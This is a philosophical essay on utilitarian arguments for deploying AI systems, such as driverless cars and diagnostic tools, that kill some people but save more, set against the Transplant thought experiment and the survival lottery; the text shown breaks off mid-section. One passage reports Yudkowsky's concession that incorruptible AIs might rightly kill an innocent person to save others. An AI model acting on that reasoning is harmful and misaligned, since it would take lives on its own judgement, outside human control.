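# Deploying AI Systems That Kill Some People and Save More: Utilitarian Arguments and the Effects of Public Reaction

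## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause deaths that would not otherwise have happened but prevent a larger number. Driverless cars are the usual example. They avoid crashes caused by drunk or sleeping drivers, but a software fault or a misaligned sensor can lead to a crash that a human driver would have avoided. Similarly, a program that reads medical scans may find many cancers that doctors miss, but occasionally its wrong answer leads a doctor away from a diagnosis she would have made alone. Regulators, firms and hospitals have to decide whether to deploy such systems. Their decision is also a test for utilitarianism, the family of moral theories in which what matters is the well-being of everyone affected, counted equally.

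Deploying an AI system that kills some people but saves more can seem obviously right to a utilitarian, because fewer people die. Critics reply that the same reasoning would permit a doctor to kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, a thought experiment philosophers call Transplant. There is also a practical difficulty, because people respond to deaths that machines cause, and their responses cause or prevent further deaths. Legislators may ban a system after an early failure, customers may avoid it, and engineers may repair it. The question is whether a utilitarian should approve of deployment when these effects are counted too.

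### An invented case

Suppose that 1,000 people die each year on one country's roads without some system, and 600 die with it. The system prevents 500 of the original deaths and causes 100 new ones. The 600 dead are then 500 people who would have died either way and 100 newly killed, meaning people who die because of the system and would have lived without it.

The question has the same structure as an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin's *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier Than You Think* (2013). Lin supposed that driverless cars halve the roughly 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States. The cars could save a net 16,000 lives by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 others who would have lived. In a harsher variant, the cars save all 32,000 and kill 31,000 others. There are still 1,000 fewer deaths, but Lin doubted that people would be so quick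 to accept this trade.

In any one year, nobody can be in both groups, because the people saved would have died without the system and the newly killed would have lived. Over a longer period the groups can overlap, since the system may save someone one year and kill them the next. Some people are newly killed because real machines make different mistakes from the ones people make. A machine that made only the mistakes people already make, and fewer of them, would kill hardly anyone who would otherwise have lived. Lin adds that new cars change the timing and circumstances of traffic, which changes which accidents occur and who is harmed in them.

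The people a system kills may also come from a different part of the population than the people it saves. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a hypothetical system that halves all road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed, and they expect some of those affected to object even though total harm falls. Air bags are a real example. By the start of 2009, they had killed 296 people and saved an estimated 28,244, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009). Of those killed, 191 were children, while 23,127 of those saved were drivers.

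Investigators confirmed the 296 deaths one at a time, but the number of people saved is an estimate. The agency's case lists give the date, state, age, sex and model of car for each death. One entry is for a five-month-old girl killed in California in September 1995, in a 1994 Toyota Camry whose speed changed by less than 10 miles an hour in the crash. An impact that mild would not normally kill a child in a safety seat, so her death is easier to attribute to the air bag. No such list exists for the people saved. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2010) explains how the agency estimated an earlier total of 27,022. The agency started from the finding that air bags cut the risk of death by 11 per cent across all crashes, and calculated how many more people would have died without them. Nobody can tell whether a particular surviving driver is one of the 27,022. People saved by driverless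 cars are even harder to identify, because there is no record of a crash that never happened.

In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) define a counterfactual miss as a bad outcome that would not have occurred had a human made the decision without the AI. In their cancer screening example, a missed tumour prompts a review of how the doctor went wrong, while hardly anyone reviews a correct diagnosis. They put the chance of discovering the AI's role at 80 per cent when it causes a cancer to be missed and 1 per cent when it leads to one being found. These figures are illustrative, but it is hard to dispute that the AI's role is more likely to be discovered after a miss.

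Even so, identifying the newly killed takes some judgement. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove under a truck crossing the road, and the Tesla's driver died. Lin argued in *Tesla Autopilot Crash* that a human driving without Autopilot would have seen the truck and braked. That is likely, but it is a claim about something that did not happen, and Lehner and Yeo warn that hindsight leads experts to overestimate how well an unaided human would have done.

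In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished identified lives, which are those of particular, known people, from statistical lives, which are known only as a number in a forecast. Before deployment, the 500 and the 100 are all statistical lives. Afterwards many of the 100 are identified and have grieving families, while most of the 500 remain statistical. Governments put a money value on statistical lives to choose between safety measures. Goodall, in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020), cautions against reading too much into this practice, because the US figure of $9.4 million is a tool for reducing anticipated deaths and does not entitle anyone to pay that sum and kill a person. Most people also don't consult the figure when deciding whether to rescue miners from a collapsed shaft.

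### The ethical terms

Act utilitarianism is the view that an act is right if no available alternative would produce more total well-being. The alternatives to deploying a system now include never deploying it, deploying it next year, deploying it in one city, and deploying it under human supervision. Rule utilitarianism is the view that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would produce the most well-being. A rule utilitarian would ask which general rule about dangerous but beneficial machines serves people best, and then whether this deployment follows it. The two views can disagree about a launch that would save lives but break a testing rule that saves more lives across all launches.

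Nobody knows beforehand how well a system will perform, so most of the argument uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If engineers give a system an 80 per cent chance of a net saving of 400 lives and a 20 per cent chance of a net loss of 200, its expected value is 0.8 × 400 − 0.2 × 200 = 280 lives. Utilitarians disagree about whether rightness depends on such forecasts or on what actually happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes a woman who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, after which the bus crashes and the teenager dies. Some utilitarians hold that she acted wrongly but without blame, while others hold that she acted rightly because she could not have foreseen the crash. Much the same disagreement applies to a regulator who approves a well-tested system that then fails.

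A decision procedure is the method people should use to decide what to do, which may differ from the standard that makes an act right. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, the classic utilitarians, all denied that people must aim at total happiness in every choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to golf, where the laws of physics govern the ball's flight but a golfer need not work them out before each shot. Act utilitarians can therefore favour a fixed rule for regulators, such as refusing every system that has not passed certain tests, if they think case-by-case estimates would go wrong too often. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, agrees that people who judge acts by their consequences should decide mostly by rules, but thinks it can be problematic to recommend rules for deciding and then deny them any part in what makes an act right. Rule utilitarianism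 avoids this separation because rules are also part of its standard of rightness.

### The ledger

The effects of deployment on survival fit into one line:

N = S − K − R

S is the number of deaths the system would prevent if nobody reacted to it, and K is the number it would cause. These are the direct effects. R, the reaction effects, is the expected number of lives lost because people and institutions respond to the system's failures. R includes any change these responses make to the deaths prevented or caused, so that nothing is counted twice. N is the net number of lives saved compared with not deploying the system.

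Traditional consequentialism can include R because it counts everything that would not have happened without the act, including the results of other people's choices. The Stanford entry mentions a narrower version, on which the results of someone else's later voluntary act are not consequences of the original act. If a woman receives a set of steak knives and kills her husband with one, his death is not a consequence of the gift. On that version, the lives lost through a legislature's needless ban might not count against the decision to deploy. The entry describes the idea as worth considering but reports that nobody is known to have developed it.

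With R = 0 the invented case is simple: N = 500 − 100 − 0 = 400.

A backlash, meaning a reaction that reduces or stops the use of the system, makes R positive. Stopping this one system can raise R to at most 400. If regulators ban it on the first day, the 100 people it would have killed live, the 500 it would have saved die, and N is zero, as it was before the system was deployed. R can exceed 400 only if the reaction also leads to deaths in other ways. For example, it could delay other systems or better versions of this one, or push people towards something more dangerous than what they did before.

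Suppose the system runs for a single trial year and its failures lead the government to block a different system for two years. The other system would have saved a net 300 lives a year. R is now 600 and N = 500 − 100 − 600 = −200, so deployment causes 200 more deaths than it prevents. But R is an expected figure, so if there is only an even chance that the government responds in this way, R falls to 300 and N rises to +100. N is negative only if the chance is above two in three.

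R is negative when reactions save lives. If an outcry over the first deaths forces a repair that prevents 50 of the 100, then R is −50 and N rises to 450. Something like this happened with air bags. In November 1996 NHTSA estimated that they had saved 1,664 people, and it had identified 31 crashes in which a passenger air bag killed a child. Officials, carmakers and insurers campaigned to move children to the back seat, the agency required new warning labels, and manufacturers fitted bags that inflate with less force. In crash data from three states, the share of children up to age three who rode in front fell from 26 per cent in 1995 to 8 per cent in 2001. Confirmed air bag deaths peaked at 52 in 1997 and were down to one in 2008. It is less clear how much of the decline was due to alarm over the deaths, because manufacturers were already working on more sophisticated air bags by late 1995.

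The ledger counts only lives. A full utilitarian account would also include injuries, grief, freedom of movement, and the years of life at stake, which are more for an infant than for an elderly driver. It would include harm to whoever deploys the system, which can be large. In Lehner and Yeo's illustrative figures, AI raises the expected value of a clinic's screening results from 0.18 to 0.40, but the clinic ends up at 0.15 after subtracting the lawsuits and censure that follow when a counterfactual miss comes to light. Such losses are not part of R, but if the clinic drops the system for fear of them and patients die as a result, those deaths are.

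### Which evidence bears on which term

Safety records compare totals, so they are good evidence on S − K but poor evidence on S or K alone. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that outside special cases even a perfect randomised experiment cannot show how many people a change harms, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without it. If deaths fall from 1,000 to 600, the system could have saved 400 people and newly killed nobody, or saved 1,000 and newly killed 600. Breaking the totals down by group narrows the range. If pedestrian deaths rise from 150 to 200 while all other deaths fall from 850 to 400, the system must have killed at least 50 people who would have lived. Investigations of single crashes, like those for air bags, can narrow it further, though judgments made in hindsight need the usual caution.

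An act utilitarian who looks only at direct effects has no reason to care whether a system achieves a net saving of 400 lives by saving 500 people and killing 100 or by saving 1,000 and killing 600. The difference may matter a great deal for R, since the deaths in K are the ones people react to.

Evidence on R is more scattered. Experiments and surveys can show how people judge a machine's errors, but they don't measure the deaths that follow from those judgments. Case histories are more direct, because researchers can sometimes estimate how many people died after a ban or a scare, though each estimate rests on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Researchers also use formal models with assumed values for the terms to find the point at which the net effect changes from fewer deaths to more. Philosophical arguments address whether R should be counted at all, and whether a death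 in K matters as much as a death that the system prevents.

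## The organ-harvesting case and the utilitarian replies

Act utilitarianism counts a death that someone causes the same as a death that someone prevents. Critics test this claim with cases in which killing one innocent person would save several others. In 1957 the Australian philosopher H. J. McCloskey described a sheriff in a place where a rape has stirred up hostility to Black people. The sheriff can prevent riots that would probably cost lives by framing a Black man whom most people believe to be guilty but whom he knows to be innocent. Or he can look for the real culprit and do his best to contain the riots. *Murderer At The Switch* (Mahon 2021) quotes the case and shows how the British philosopher Philippa Foot adapted it.

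Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, replaced the sheriff with a judge who can save five hostages from rioters only by having an innocent man executed. She compared this with medical cases. In one, five patients each need a fifth of a dose of a scarce drug, and another patient needs the whole dose. Foot thought the doctors should give it to the five. Yet most people would not let doctors kill a man to make a life-saving serum from his body, or to get spare parts for patients who need them. Foot argued that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them, so doctors should favor the five when sharing out help but may not injure someone to provide it. In a short reply, Elizabeth Anscombe did not accept Foot's verdict on the drug. She argued that a doctor who gives the whole dose to one patient wrongs none of the five, because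 he did not owe it to any of them.

Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the organ case its usual form in 1976 and revised it in *The Trolley Problem* (1985), where she named it Transplant. Two patients need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart, and all five will die today without them. A healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks for his organs, and he answers, "Sorry. I deeply sympathize, but no." Operating anyway would mean "a net saving of four lives", but everyone Thomson asked thought it impermissible. Nye (2014), in *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants*, cites research by John Mikhail in which 92 per cent of a diverse group said the transplant was wrong. In the same research, 90 per cent said it was permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one.

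The argument against act utilitarianism is that it must be false because it implies that the surgeon should operate, which is plainly wrong. If he operates, five people live and one dies, and if he does not, one lives and five die. Operating therefore produces the most well-being, assuming that the six lives are about equally good and nothing else changes. The philosophers Stoner and Swartwood treat the case as a counterexample to one belief, that it is permissible to kill one person to save five. Someone can give up that belief and still think that the number of lives saved matters a great deal.

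As Thomson tells it, the case does not quite support this conclusion. Mahon credits a former student, Elizabeth Brassfield, with observing that the dying patients must be compatible with one another and that each has the organs the others need. In the 1985 version, the heart patient has two lungs and two kidneys, enough to save the other four. Killing him would leave five people alive and one dead, the same result as killing the young man, and the heart patient would have died that day anyway. Critics can easily repair the case by adding that the patients' illnesses have ruined their other organs. But the case needs more additions of this sort, and several of the utilitarian replies depend on how far these additions take the case from anything a real doctor could face.

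### Lost trust in hospitals

Utilitarians often reply that the killing would cause more deaths than it prevented, because people would hear about it. Patients who feared for their organs would put off check-ups, and some would die of treatable illnesses. These deaths are reaction effects. In the ledger, S is 5, K is 1, and R is the expected number of people who die because they no longer trust hospitals.

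Suppose that discovery would cost 1,000 lives. This could happen if ten million people normally see a doctor and one in 10,000 of them stays away and dies as a result. If p is the probability of discovery, then

N = 5 − 1 − 1,000p = 4 − 1,000p

N is zero when p is 0.004, so the killing is expected to lead to more deaths than it prevents if the risk of discovery is above 0.4 per cent. At a risk of 1 per cent, the expected result is six more deaths than if the surgeon did nothing, and at 0.1 per cent it is three fewer. The threshold would be 4 per cent if discovery led to 100 deaths, and 0.04 per cent if it led to 10,000.

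A real surgeon could hardly keep the risk below 0.4 per cent. Transplants require a team, and the young man's family will want to know what happened to him. If ten people know the secret and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving it away, the risk of discovery is already about 1 per cent.

Chappell (2012), in *Counterexamples to Consequentialism*, gives a version of this reply. A reader of his blog objected that if hospitals took organs whenever doing so saved more lives, they would be better hospitals by utilitarian standards, so a utilitarian should welcome the collapse of the trust that prevents this. Chappell answered that people would die because they avoided medical care. People are not self-sacrificing enough to visit a place where doctors might take their organs without warning. The survival lottery, an imagined scheme that openly picks donors by lot, would at least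 warn them. The reader replied that Chappell had to regard this reluctance as a brute emotional fact, while opponents of utilitarianism can regard it as a sound moral belief. This disagreement does not affect the number of deaths, since avoiding care is just as dangerous when the reason for it is bad.

Another complaint is that the reply gives the right verdict for the wrong reason. Frey (1984), in *Utility and Rights*, points out that side effects on other people provide no direct reason against killing the victim. Any indirect reason they provide disappears if somebody can neutralise them, and if they were good, they would even be a reason to kill. Most people think the surgeon wrongs the young man, and that this has little to do with other patients cancelling their appointments.

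This complaint is partly unfair, because a utilitarian does count the young man's death as a loss, shown as K in the calculation. Frey also grants that side effects carry some weight, and traces the trouble to resting the whole argument on them. But the rest of the complaint is hard to answer. In the calculation, the killing changes from wrong to right when the risk of discovery falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and hardly anyone's moral judgement would change with it. Foot ran a similar test on the judge. If framing a man is wrong because it corrupts the courts, people should be less horrified when a private individual kills someone and passes the victim off as the criminal. She thought they would still be horrified. So people probably don't condemn the surgeon out of fear of hospitals.

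It is less clear that this counts against utilitarianism. The appeal to lost trust gives the right answer about what surgeons should do in nearly every real case, but anyone who doesn't already believe that only well-being matters will find it an inadequate explanation of why killing is wrong.

### Surgeons who think they have found an exception

Critics can remove the fear by stipulating that nobody will ever find out. Then p is zero, N is 4, and the surgeon should operate. The philosopher Frances Kamm (2024) rejects the objection that perfect secrecy is unrealistic. She compares such cases to scientific experiments because philosophers construct them so that rival theories imply different verdicts, even if the result looks artificial.

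Chappell replies that the surgeon's evidence matters as well as the outcome. A surgeon who kills a patient and gets away with it was almost certainly not justified in expecting to, so utilitarians can condemn him as reckless even if everything turned out for the best. Suppose he puts the risk of discovery at 0.1 per cent, well below the threshold, but there is a one in 20 chance that he has badly misjudged the situation and the real risk is 10 per cent. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 10, or about 0.6 per cent, which is above the threshold, so he should not operate.

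*Consequentialism, compassion and confidence* (2009), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, also warns against being far too confident about long-term effects. Its main example is Communism, which sacrificed millions of lives for a utopia that never came. The post calls most ethical thought experiments unhelpful because they build in the same overconfidence. Foot had already answered part of this worry by remarking that some medical outcomes are so certain that it would be a quibble to call them merely probable. A man will certainly die if his heart is removed, but a hospital can be much less sure of keeping a murder secret for decades.

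Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, thinks that people who reason this way are biased as well as ignorant. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he suggests that humans evolved to believe sincerely that they are acting for the good of others when they are in fact benefiting themselves. He calls this running on corrupted hardware. Such a person will sometimes find it obvious that seizing power or killing somebody would be best for everyone, but that conviction is poor evidence that it would be. Yudkowsky therefore favours rules with no exception for good causes, such as a rule against murder "even for the good of the tribe". A rule that banned only murders wrongly believed to be beneficial would be useless, because a would-be murderer would think his belief was correct.

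In one of Thomson's variations on Transplant, the surgeon fits this description. He was overworked and carelessly gave the five patients the wrong drug, which destroyed their organs. If they die, he will have killed five people, so he has a strong personal motive for concluding that the young man's death would be for the best. Thomson thinks it would still be wrong for him to operate, and on Yudkowsky's account nobody, least of all the surgeon, should trust his judgement that operating is permissible.

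When a philosopher stipulates that the murder is certain to save five, Yudkowsky suggests replying that no human could know this. In the same reply, he grants that a society of AIs with no tendency to be corrupted by power could know it, and that the killing would be right for them. He admits that the reply seems like a dodge, because people do face choices of this general kind. Every legal system, for example, has to strike some balance between imprisoning innocent people and letting guilty people go free. The exemption for AIs is also open to doubt, since the humans who build and train them would have the bias he describes.

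These arguments give surgeons excellent reasons to refuse, but they do not remove the principled objection. A critic can stipulate that the surgeon knows, with justified certainty, that the killing will save five people and stay secret. Chappell thinks the killing would be justified if the voice of God somehow assured the surgeon that nobody would ever find out.

### A murderer who needs to be caught

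In "The Moral Murderer" (2012), which Chappell's post discusses at length, Eduardo Rivera-López tried to construct a counterexample that doesn't depend on perfect secrecy. He thought an effective case should keep the normal connections between causes and effects and should not undermine institutions that utilitarians approve of. He drew on some highly inconclusive evidence that each execution saves 18 lives by deterring murderers. In his example, this is true and widely known, and Tom, a poor man in Oklahoma, considers killing a woman in an especially brutal way so that the state will execute him.

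Tom's crime kills his victim for certain and, with probability q, leads to his own execution, which saves 18 people. The expected net saving is 18q − q − 1 = 17q − 1 lives, which is positive if q is more than one in 17, or about 6 per cent. The plan only works if the police catch Tom, so discovery is not an obstacle. The crime also doesn't weaken an institution the way organ theft weakens hospitals, because the courts do what the public expects of them.

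Chappell concedes that the murder could be worthwhile if the facts were as described, but he doubts that it could be Tom's best option. Anyone intelligent and committed enough to consider such a plan could find better ways to help people, and under act utilitarianism the murder is wrong if a better option exists. Rivera-López replies that Tom still does more good than most people and so, on a consequentialist view, deserves less blame than they do. Chappell is not sure about this, because Tom's execution prevents anything else he might have achieved. Chappell adds that a man who prefers murder to an equally effective kind of charity has something badly wrong with his character, whatever the results.

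One of the blog's readers also objected that hardly anyone believes an execution saves 18 lives, so people who condemn Tom are probably still imagining a murder that does more harm than good. Rivera-López has replaced perfect secrecy with a deterrent effect that is almost as hard to believe. Even so, his example limits what utilitarians can achieve by appealing to public trust. The appeal works when a killing would damage an institution that people depend on, and one can imagine killings that would not.

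### Dispositions and rules

R. M. Hare, a British utilitarian, was more interested in the principles people should live by than in single acts. In his reply to the philosopher J. L. Mackie in Frey's volume, he divides moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles they have absorbed so thoroughly that they feel bad about breaking them. At the critical level, they choose those principles by asking which ones, if generally accepted, would best serve everyone's interests, counted equally. Only God or an imaginary perfect thinker, whom Hare calls the archangel, could do critical thinking without error.

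Hare illustrates the difference with a man who intensely desires a woman who only slightly prefers to refuse him. Comparing the strength of their preferences could favour the man. But a principle that protects everyone from unwanted interference with their bodies serves people far better than one that lets whoever has the stronger desire prevail, and it gives her the right to refuse. The same principle protects the young man in Transplant. A surgeon who has absorbed it will be horrified at the thought of killing him and will not calculate whether doing so would be for the best.

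Hare's account fits ordinary morality well and explains why people find Transplant so repellent. But the rights it recognizes are prima facie, meaning that other considerations can override them, and an archangel who knew that the killing would save five people and do no further harm would operate. Hare complains that many bad arguments against utilitarianism depend on contrived examples, but his theory still implies that the killing would be right in this one. It also leaves the surgeon in the position that Hooker found problematic, using a rule to decide what to do while believing that the rule plays no part in making the act right. Scott Woodcock asks in the title of a 2017 article, "When Will a Consequentialist Push You in Front of a Trolley?" On Hare's account, someone with a good upbringing will almost never do it, but an archangel will do it whenever it would have the best consequences.

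Rule utilitarians can give a single answer, because they think rules determine which acts are right. If people generally accepted a rule allowing surgeons to kill patients for their organs, patients would know about it and stay away. Such a rule would produce less well-being than a ban, so the surgeon who kills the young man breaks the better rule and acts wrongly. Perfect secrecy doesn't change this, because although one surgeon may be able to hide one killing, people can't generally accept a rule they have never heard of. McCloskey invented the sheriff case as an objection to rule utilitarianism, which he called restricted utilitarianism, but rule utilitarians can give much the same answer to it. If everyone knew that sheriffs were allowed to frame innocent people to keep the peace, a conviction would no longer calm anyone.

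The best-known objection to rule utilitarianism is that it collapses into act utilitarianism. The rule "never kill a patient for organs" would save more lives with the exception "unless the killing saves more people and nobody will find out", provided surgeons applied the exception correctly. The same reasoning supports every other exception that would increase well-being, and a rule with all of these exceptions permits exactly the acts that act utilitarianism permits. Frey lists this objection among the attacks that ended rule utilitarianism's brief dominance of the debate in the 1960s and 1970s.

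A rule utilitarian can answer that surgeons would not apply the exception correctly. Rule utilitarianism judges a rule by the effects of people accepting it, including their mistakes and abuses. On the figures used above, 250 secret killings would gain 1,000 lives and a single discovery would lose 1,000, so the exception is worth having only if surgeons get caught less than once in every 250 killings. Some patients would also stay away because they knew the exception existed, even if no surgeon ever got caught. The plain ban is therefore better than the ban with the exception, and rule utilitarianism does not collapse into act utilitarianism.

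The rule-utilitarian answer is harder to defend if a surgeon knows that his killing will stay secret and encourage nobody else. The ban does good because other people accept it, and they will go on accepting it whether or not he operates. If rules matter only because they make people better off, it is hard to see why he should keep this one when breaking it would save four more lives than keeping it would. Critics call keeping it anyway rule worship. A rule utilitarian has to say that there is something right about following the best rules even when it does no good, which is close to what opponents of utilitarianism have been saying about the ban on killing.

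### Distrusting the intuition

Utilitarians can also question whether people's horror at Transplant is good evidence that the killing is wrong. Almost every murder in real life is a disaster, so people have good reason to develop a strong aversion to murder. That aversion may persist when a philosopher stipulates away everything that normally makes murder harmful. The story also gives the two sides unequal attention, because the young man is shown refusing, while the other five are described by little more than the organs they need. Nye offers a similar explanation, in which harming people usually has worse expected consequences than failing to prevent harm, and the harms people inflict tend to be more noticeable than the ones they prevent by inflicting them. When the five are in plain view and their rescue is certain, as in the trolley case, most people approve of killing one.

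Nye's general reason for not trusting intuitions too far is that someone could devise a theory to fit any set of them. A racist could devise a theory to fit his, and the fit would not make it more credible. A moral theory therefore needs more in its favour than a good match with people's first reactions.

But this approach can equally well discredit the intuition about the trolley. The philosopher Peter Unger suggested that people group the man on the side track with the five, as if the trolley already threatened all six, and so overlook that he would have been safe if nobody had interfered. Nye changes the story to make this harder to miss. In the new version, the only way to divert the trolley is to ram a second one into it, after which both roll down a hill and crush someone asleep in a hammock. People may well think that doing this is wrong. If so, the mistake was to approve of diverting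 the trolley in the original case, and the ban on killing applies more widely than most people suppose. Nye leans towards this view, and thinks the ban is plausible enough to put the initial burden of proof on people who want to abolish it. Mahon notes that Thomson eventually decided that a bystander may not divert the trolley either.

Utilitarians also rely on intuitions, such as the belief that doctors should save the larger group. Most people find this obvious, but Anscombe didn't. She thought that numbers were a perfectly intelligible reason for a choice but not a compulsory one. Explaining where the reaction to Transplant comes from can reasonably make someone less sure that the killing is wrong, but concluding that it is right takes a separate argument.

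### A million organs

Some utilitarians argue that rival theories have equally unattractive implications. Suppose scientists could grow enough organs in a laboratory from a donor's body to save a million people, but the procedure would kill him. An absolutist, who thinks killing an innocent person is always wrong, has to let the million die. It would also be absurd to forbid a procedure that would certainly save millions of people but had a tiny chance of killing the patient, so absolutists need to explain why a chance of killing is acceptable when killing is not.

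Most people are probably moderates, who forbid killing one person to save five but allow it when enough lives are at stake. Foot left room for this view, saying that she was not arguing for a ban on injuring one person for the sake of others "whatever the balance of good and evil". But a moderate has to say how many lives are enough, and any particular number seems arbitrary. For example, it is unclear why killing one person would be wrong if it saved 999 people but right if it saved 1,000.

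Portmore, in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, defines an agent-centred restriction as a ban on a type of act that holds even when breaking it would prevent two or more other people from each doing something morally comparable. Many philosophers regard the presence of such restrictions in ordinary morality as a decisive objection to judging acts by their consequences. But the restrictions are also puzzling, because we might expect someone who thinks murder is terrible to want as few murders as possible. Portmore argues that a theory based on consequences can accommodate them better than the usual alternatives can, though a theory that did so would no longer be utilitarian.

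Utilitarians add that the ban on killing favours people who happen to be healthy. If the six people in Transplant did not know which of them had the healthy organs, each would have a five in six chance of survival if the surgeon operated and a one in six chance if he did not. All six would want him to operate. This is a powerful argument for anyone who thinks that, to be fair, people should choose as if they did not know their own positions. But the young man does know his position and has already refused, and it is not obvious why an agreement he never made should count against him.

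Problems for other theories do not solve the problem for utilitarianism, and the moderate's problem seems less serious in this case. Moderates share most people's judgements about five lives and about a million, and lack only a good account of the numbers in between. Many familiar distinctions are unclear in the same way, such as how many grains of sand make a heap, where five are too few and a million are enough. But moderates cannot object to utilitarians merely for being willing to trade one life against others, because at some number moderates would do so too.

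### Accepting the conclusion

The remaining option is to agree that the surgeon should operate. Chappell calls this "a bitter pill to swallow", but says he has no trouble endorsing the killing once he vividly imagines the lives of the five who would otherwise die. He endorses it only if the surgeon has completely reliable testimony that the killing will save the most innocent lives and have no unintended long-run consequences. No real surgeon has ever had such testimony, so Chappell can accept the conclusion and still think it wrong for anyone in a real hospital to take organs from an unwilling patient.

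Utilitarians less often mention that if the surgeon should operate, then the young man should have said yes, because volunteering would have saved five lives and ended one. They can't avoid this conclusion by appealing to lost trust, since a volunteer would not frighten anyone away from hospitals. They can say that blaming him for refusing would be pointless or harmful, as hardly anybody could bring themselves to agree. But most people think that he does nothing wrong by refusing.

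An act utilitarian who accepts all this thinks that saving enough people can justify killing others. They have no objection in principle to a machine that kills 100 people and saves 500, and would oppose it only if its other consequences were bad enough or if some alternative would do more good.

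## Whether deploying a risky system resembles killing a donor

Most people think the surgeon in Transplant should not operate. To be consistent, they should also oppose deploying a system that kills 100 people and saves 500, unless the two acts differ in some way that matters morally.

In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) thinks it is useful to compare driverless cars to trolley cases even if the two turn out to be very different, because working out the differences is a good way to learn what matters. He also discusses Nassim JafariNaimi's objection that the comparison reduces ethics to numbers and leaves out uncertainty and long-term effects.

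### Comparing the two cases

The surgeon kills the young man to use his body as a means of saving the five patients, who would die if he escaped. The 100 people whom the driverless cars newly kill die as a side effect of deployment, since the other 500 would be just as safe if those 100 survived their crashes. A company would be more like the surgeon if it released an unready system so that its engineers could learn from the fatal crashes.

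It can be wrong to cause a death even as a side effect. Nye borrows an example from Foot in which the only way to reach five drowning people in time is to drive over someone who is in the way. The death doesn't help the driver reach them, yet running the person over seems about as bad as killing someone for his organs. Nye concludes that whether a death is a means or a side effect makes no moral difference in itself. He thinks ordinary driving is permissible because a driver who checks her brakes is extremely unlikely to kill anyone. A single trip in a driverless car can be just as unlikely to kill anyone, but a company with a million cars on the road can be almost certain that some of them will.

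Foot's driver and the surgeon both know who will die, but a regulator who approves driverless cars does not. Suppose the invented country has ten million people, all equally exposed to traffic. The system cuts each person's yearly risk of dying in traffic from 10 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000 but adds a new risk of 1 in 100,000, for a total of 6 in 100,000. Everyone who bears the new risk also gets the protection, whereas the young man gets nothing from the surgeon's operation.

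The surgeon would kill one person by operating but would only let five people die by refusing. A carmaker could draw the same contrast between running people over and failing to rescue them from other people's driving. A government would find this harder because it builds the roads, licenses the drivers and sets the speed limits. It is hardly a bystander to the 1,000 existing deaths, and if it refuses to allow the new system, it is keeping a more dangerous one.

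Finally, the young man has refused. Someone who orders a driverless taxi accepts some risk, but a cyclist riding next to it has not agreed to any. She never agreed to share the road with human drivers either, so if her lack of consent were enough to rule out driverless cars, it would also rule out ordinary traffic.

### The survival lottery

Deployment seems better than Transplant partly because it spreads the risk and benefits the people who bear it, but organ harvesting could do both. In *The Survival Lottery* (1975), Harris imagines two dying patients, Y, who needs a heart, and Z, who needs lungs. They complain that doctors who refuse to kill a healthy man for them prefer the lives of the lucky to those of the unlucky. They accept that doctors can't seize people off the street, so they propose a public scheme. Everyone gets a number, and whenever transplants could save two or more patients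 and no organs are available from natural deaths, a computer picks a donor at random and doctors kill him.

The lottery could have the same figures as the driverless cars. Suppose 1,000 people a year die because they can't get an organ, and the lottery saves 500 of them by killing 100 donors. If all ten million people are equally likely to need an organ, each person's yearly risk again falls from 10 in 100,000 to 6. Yet many people who would welcome the cars would be appalled by the lottery.

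Harris considers the objection that people might live in fear of being chosen as donors, but he points out that the risk could be smaller than that of dying on the roads, which few people live in fear of. He grants that rounding up unwilling donors would distress everyone involved, and that perhaps only long education or propaganda could get people used to it. A utilitarian could reject the lottery if this distress, or abuse by corrupt programmers, did enough harm.

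Others object that it is unfair to die because a computer picked one's number. Peter Singer, in *Utility and the Survival Lottery* (1977), replies that it is just as unfair to die because one caught a kidney disease. He thinks inflicting one death is not unfair if it is the only way to prevent four such deaths.

Harris has Y and Z object to taking organs only from people who are already dying, an alternative that might seem better given Brassfield's observation about the heart patient. They say it would treat sick people's lives as worth less than healthy people's. With the lottery in place, Y and Z are no longer bound to die, so nobody can say that they have nothing to lose.

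Harris thinks the most promising objection is that people have a right to defend themselves and need not sacrifice their lives for others. But he finds it paradoxical, because everyone would be safer with the lottery than without it.

Another objection, which Harris (1978) attributes to J. G. Hanink, is that Y and Z can't have a donor killed without intending his death, whereas a doctor who fails to save them need not intend theirs. In the original paper, Y and Z had already replied that they only want the donor's organs, and that it is just too bad if he can't live without them. This is a poor reply, because the lottery can't save anyone without cutting a donor open. Driverless cars are different because they could save all 500 people without a single crash.

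Lower risk for everyone is therefore not enough to explain why someone would accept the cars and reject the lottery. A more likely reason is that the lottery requires officials to find a particular man, who knows what is coming and refuses, and kill him for his organs. Deploying driverless cars requires nothing like this. This difference matters to people who believe it is wrong to use others as a means. To a utilitarian, it matters only through its effects, such as the terror of being hunted.

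### Epidemic

In a 2013 post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, the philosopher Julian Savulescu tries to remove the terror from the donor case. He imagines an epidemic that infects every human being and leaves them all unconscious. One person in six will recover and the rest will die within days. On the second day, doctors can test who will recover. If they drain the blood of one of these people, they kill him but get enough antibodies to save five others. Savulescu would choose a policy of Extraction, which gives everyone a five in six chance of survival, over a policy of Inaction, which gives everyone a one in six chance.

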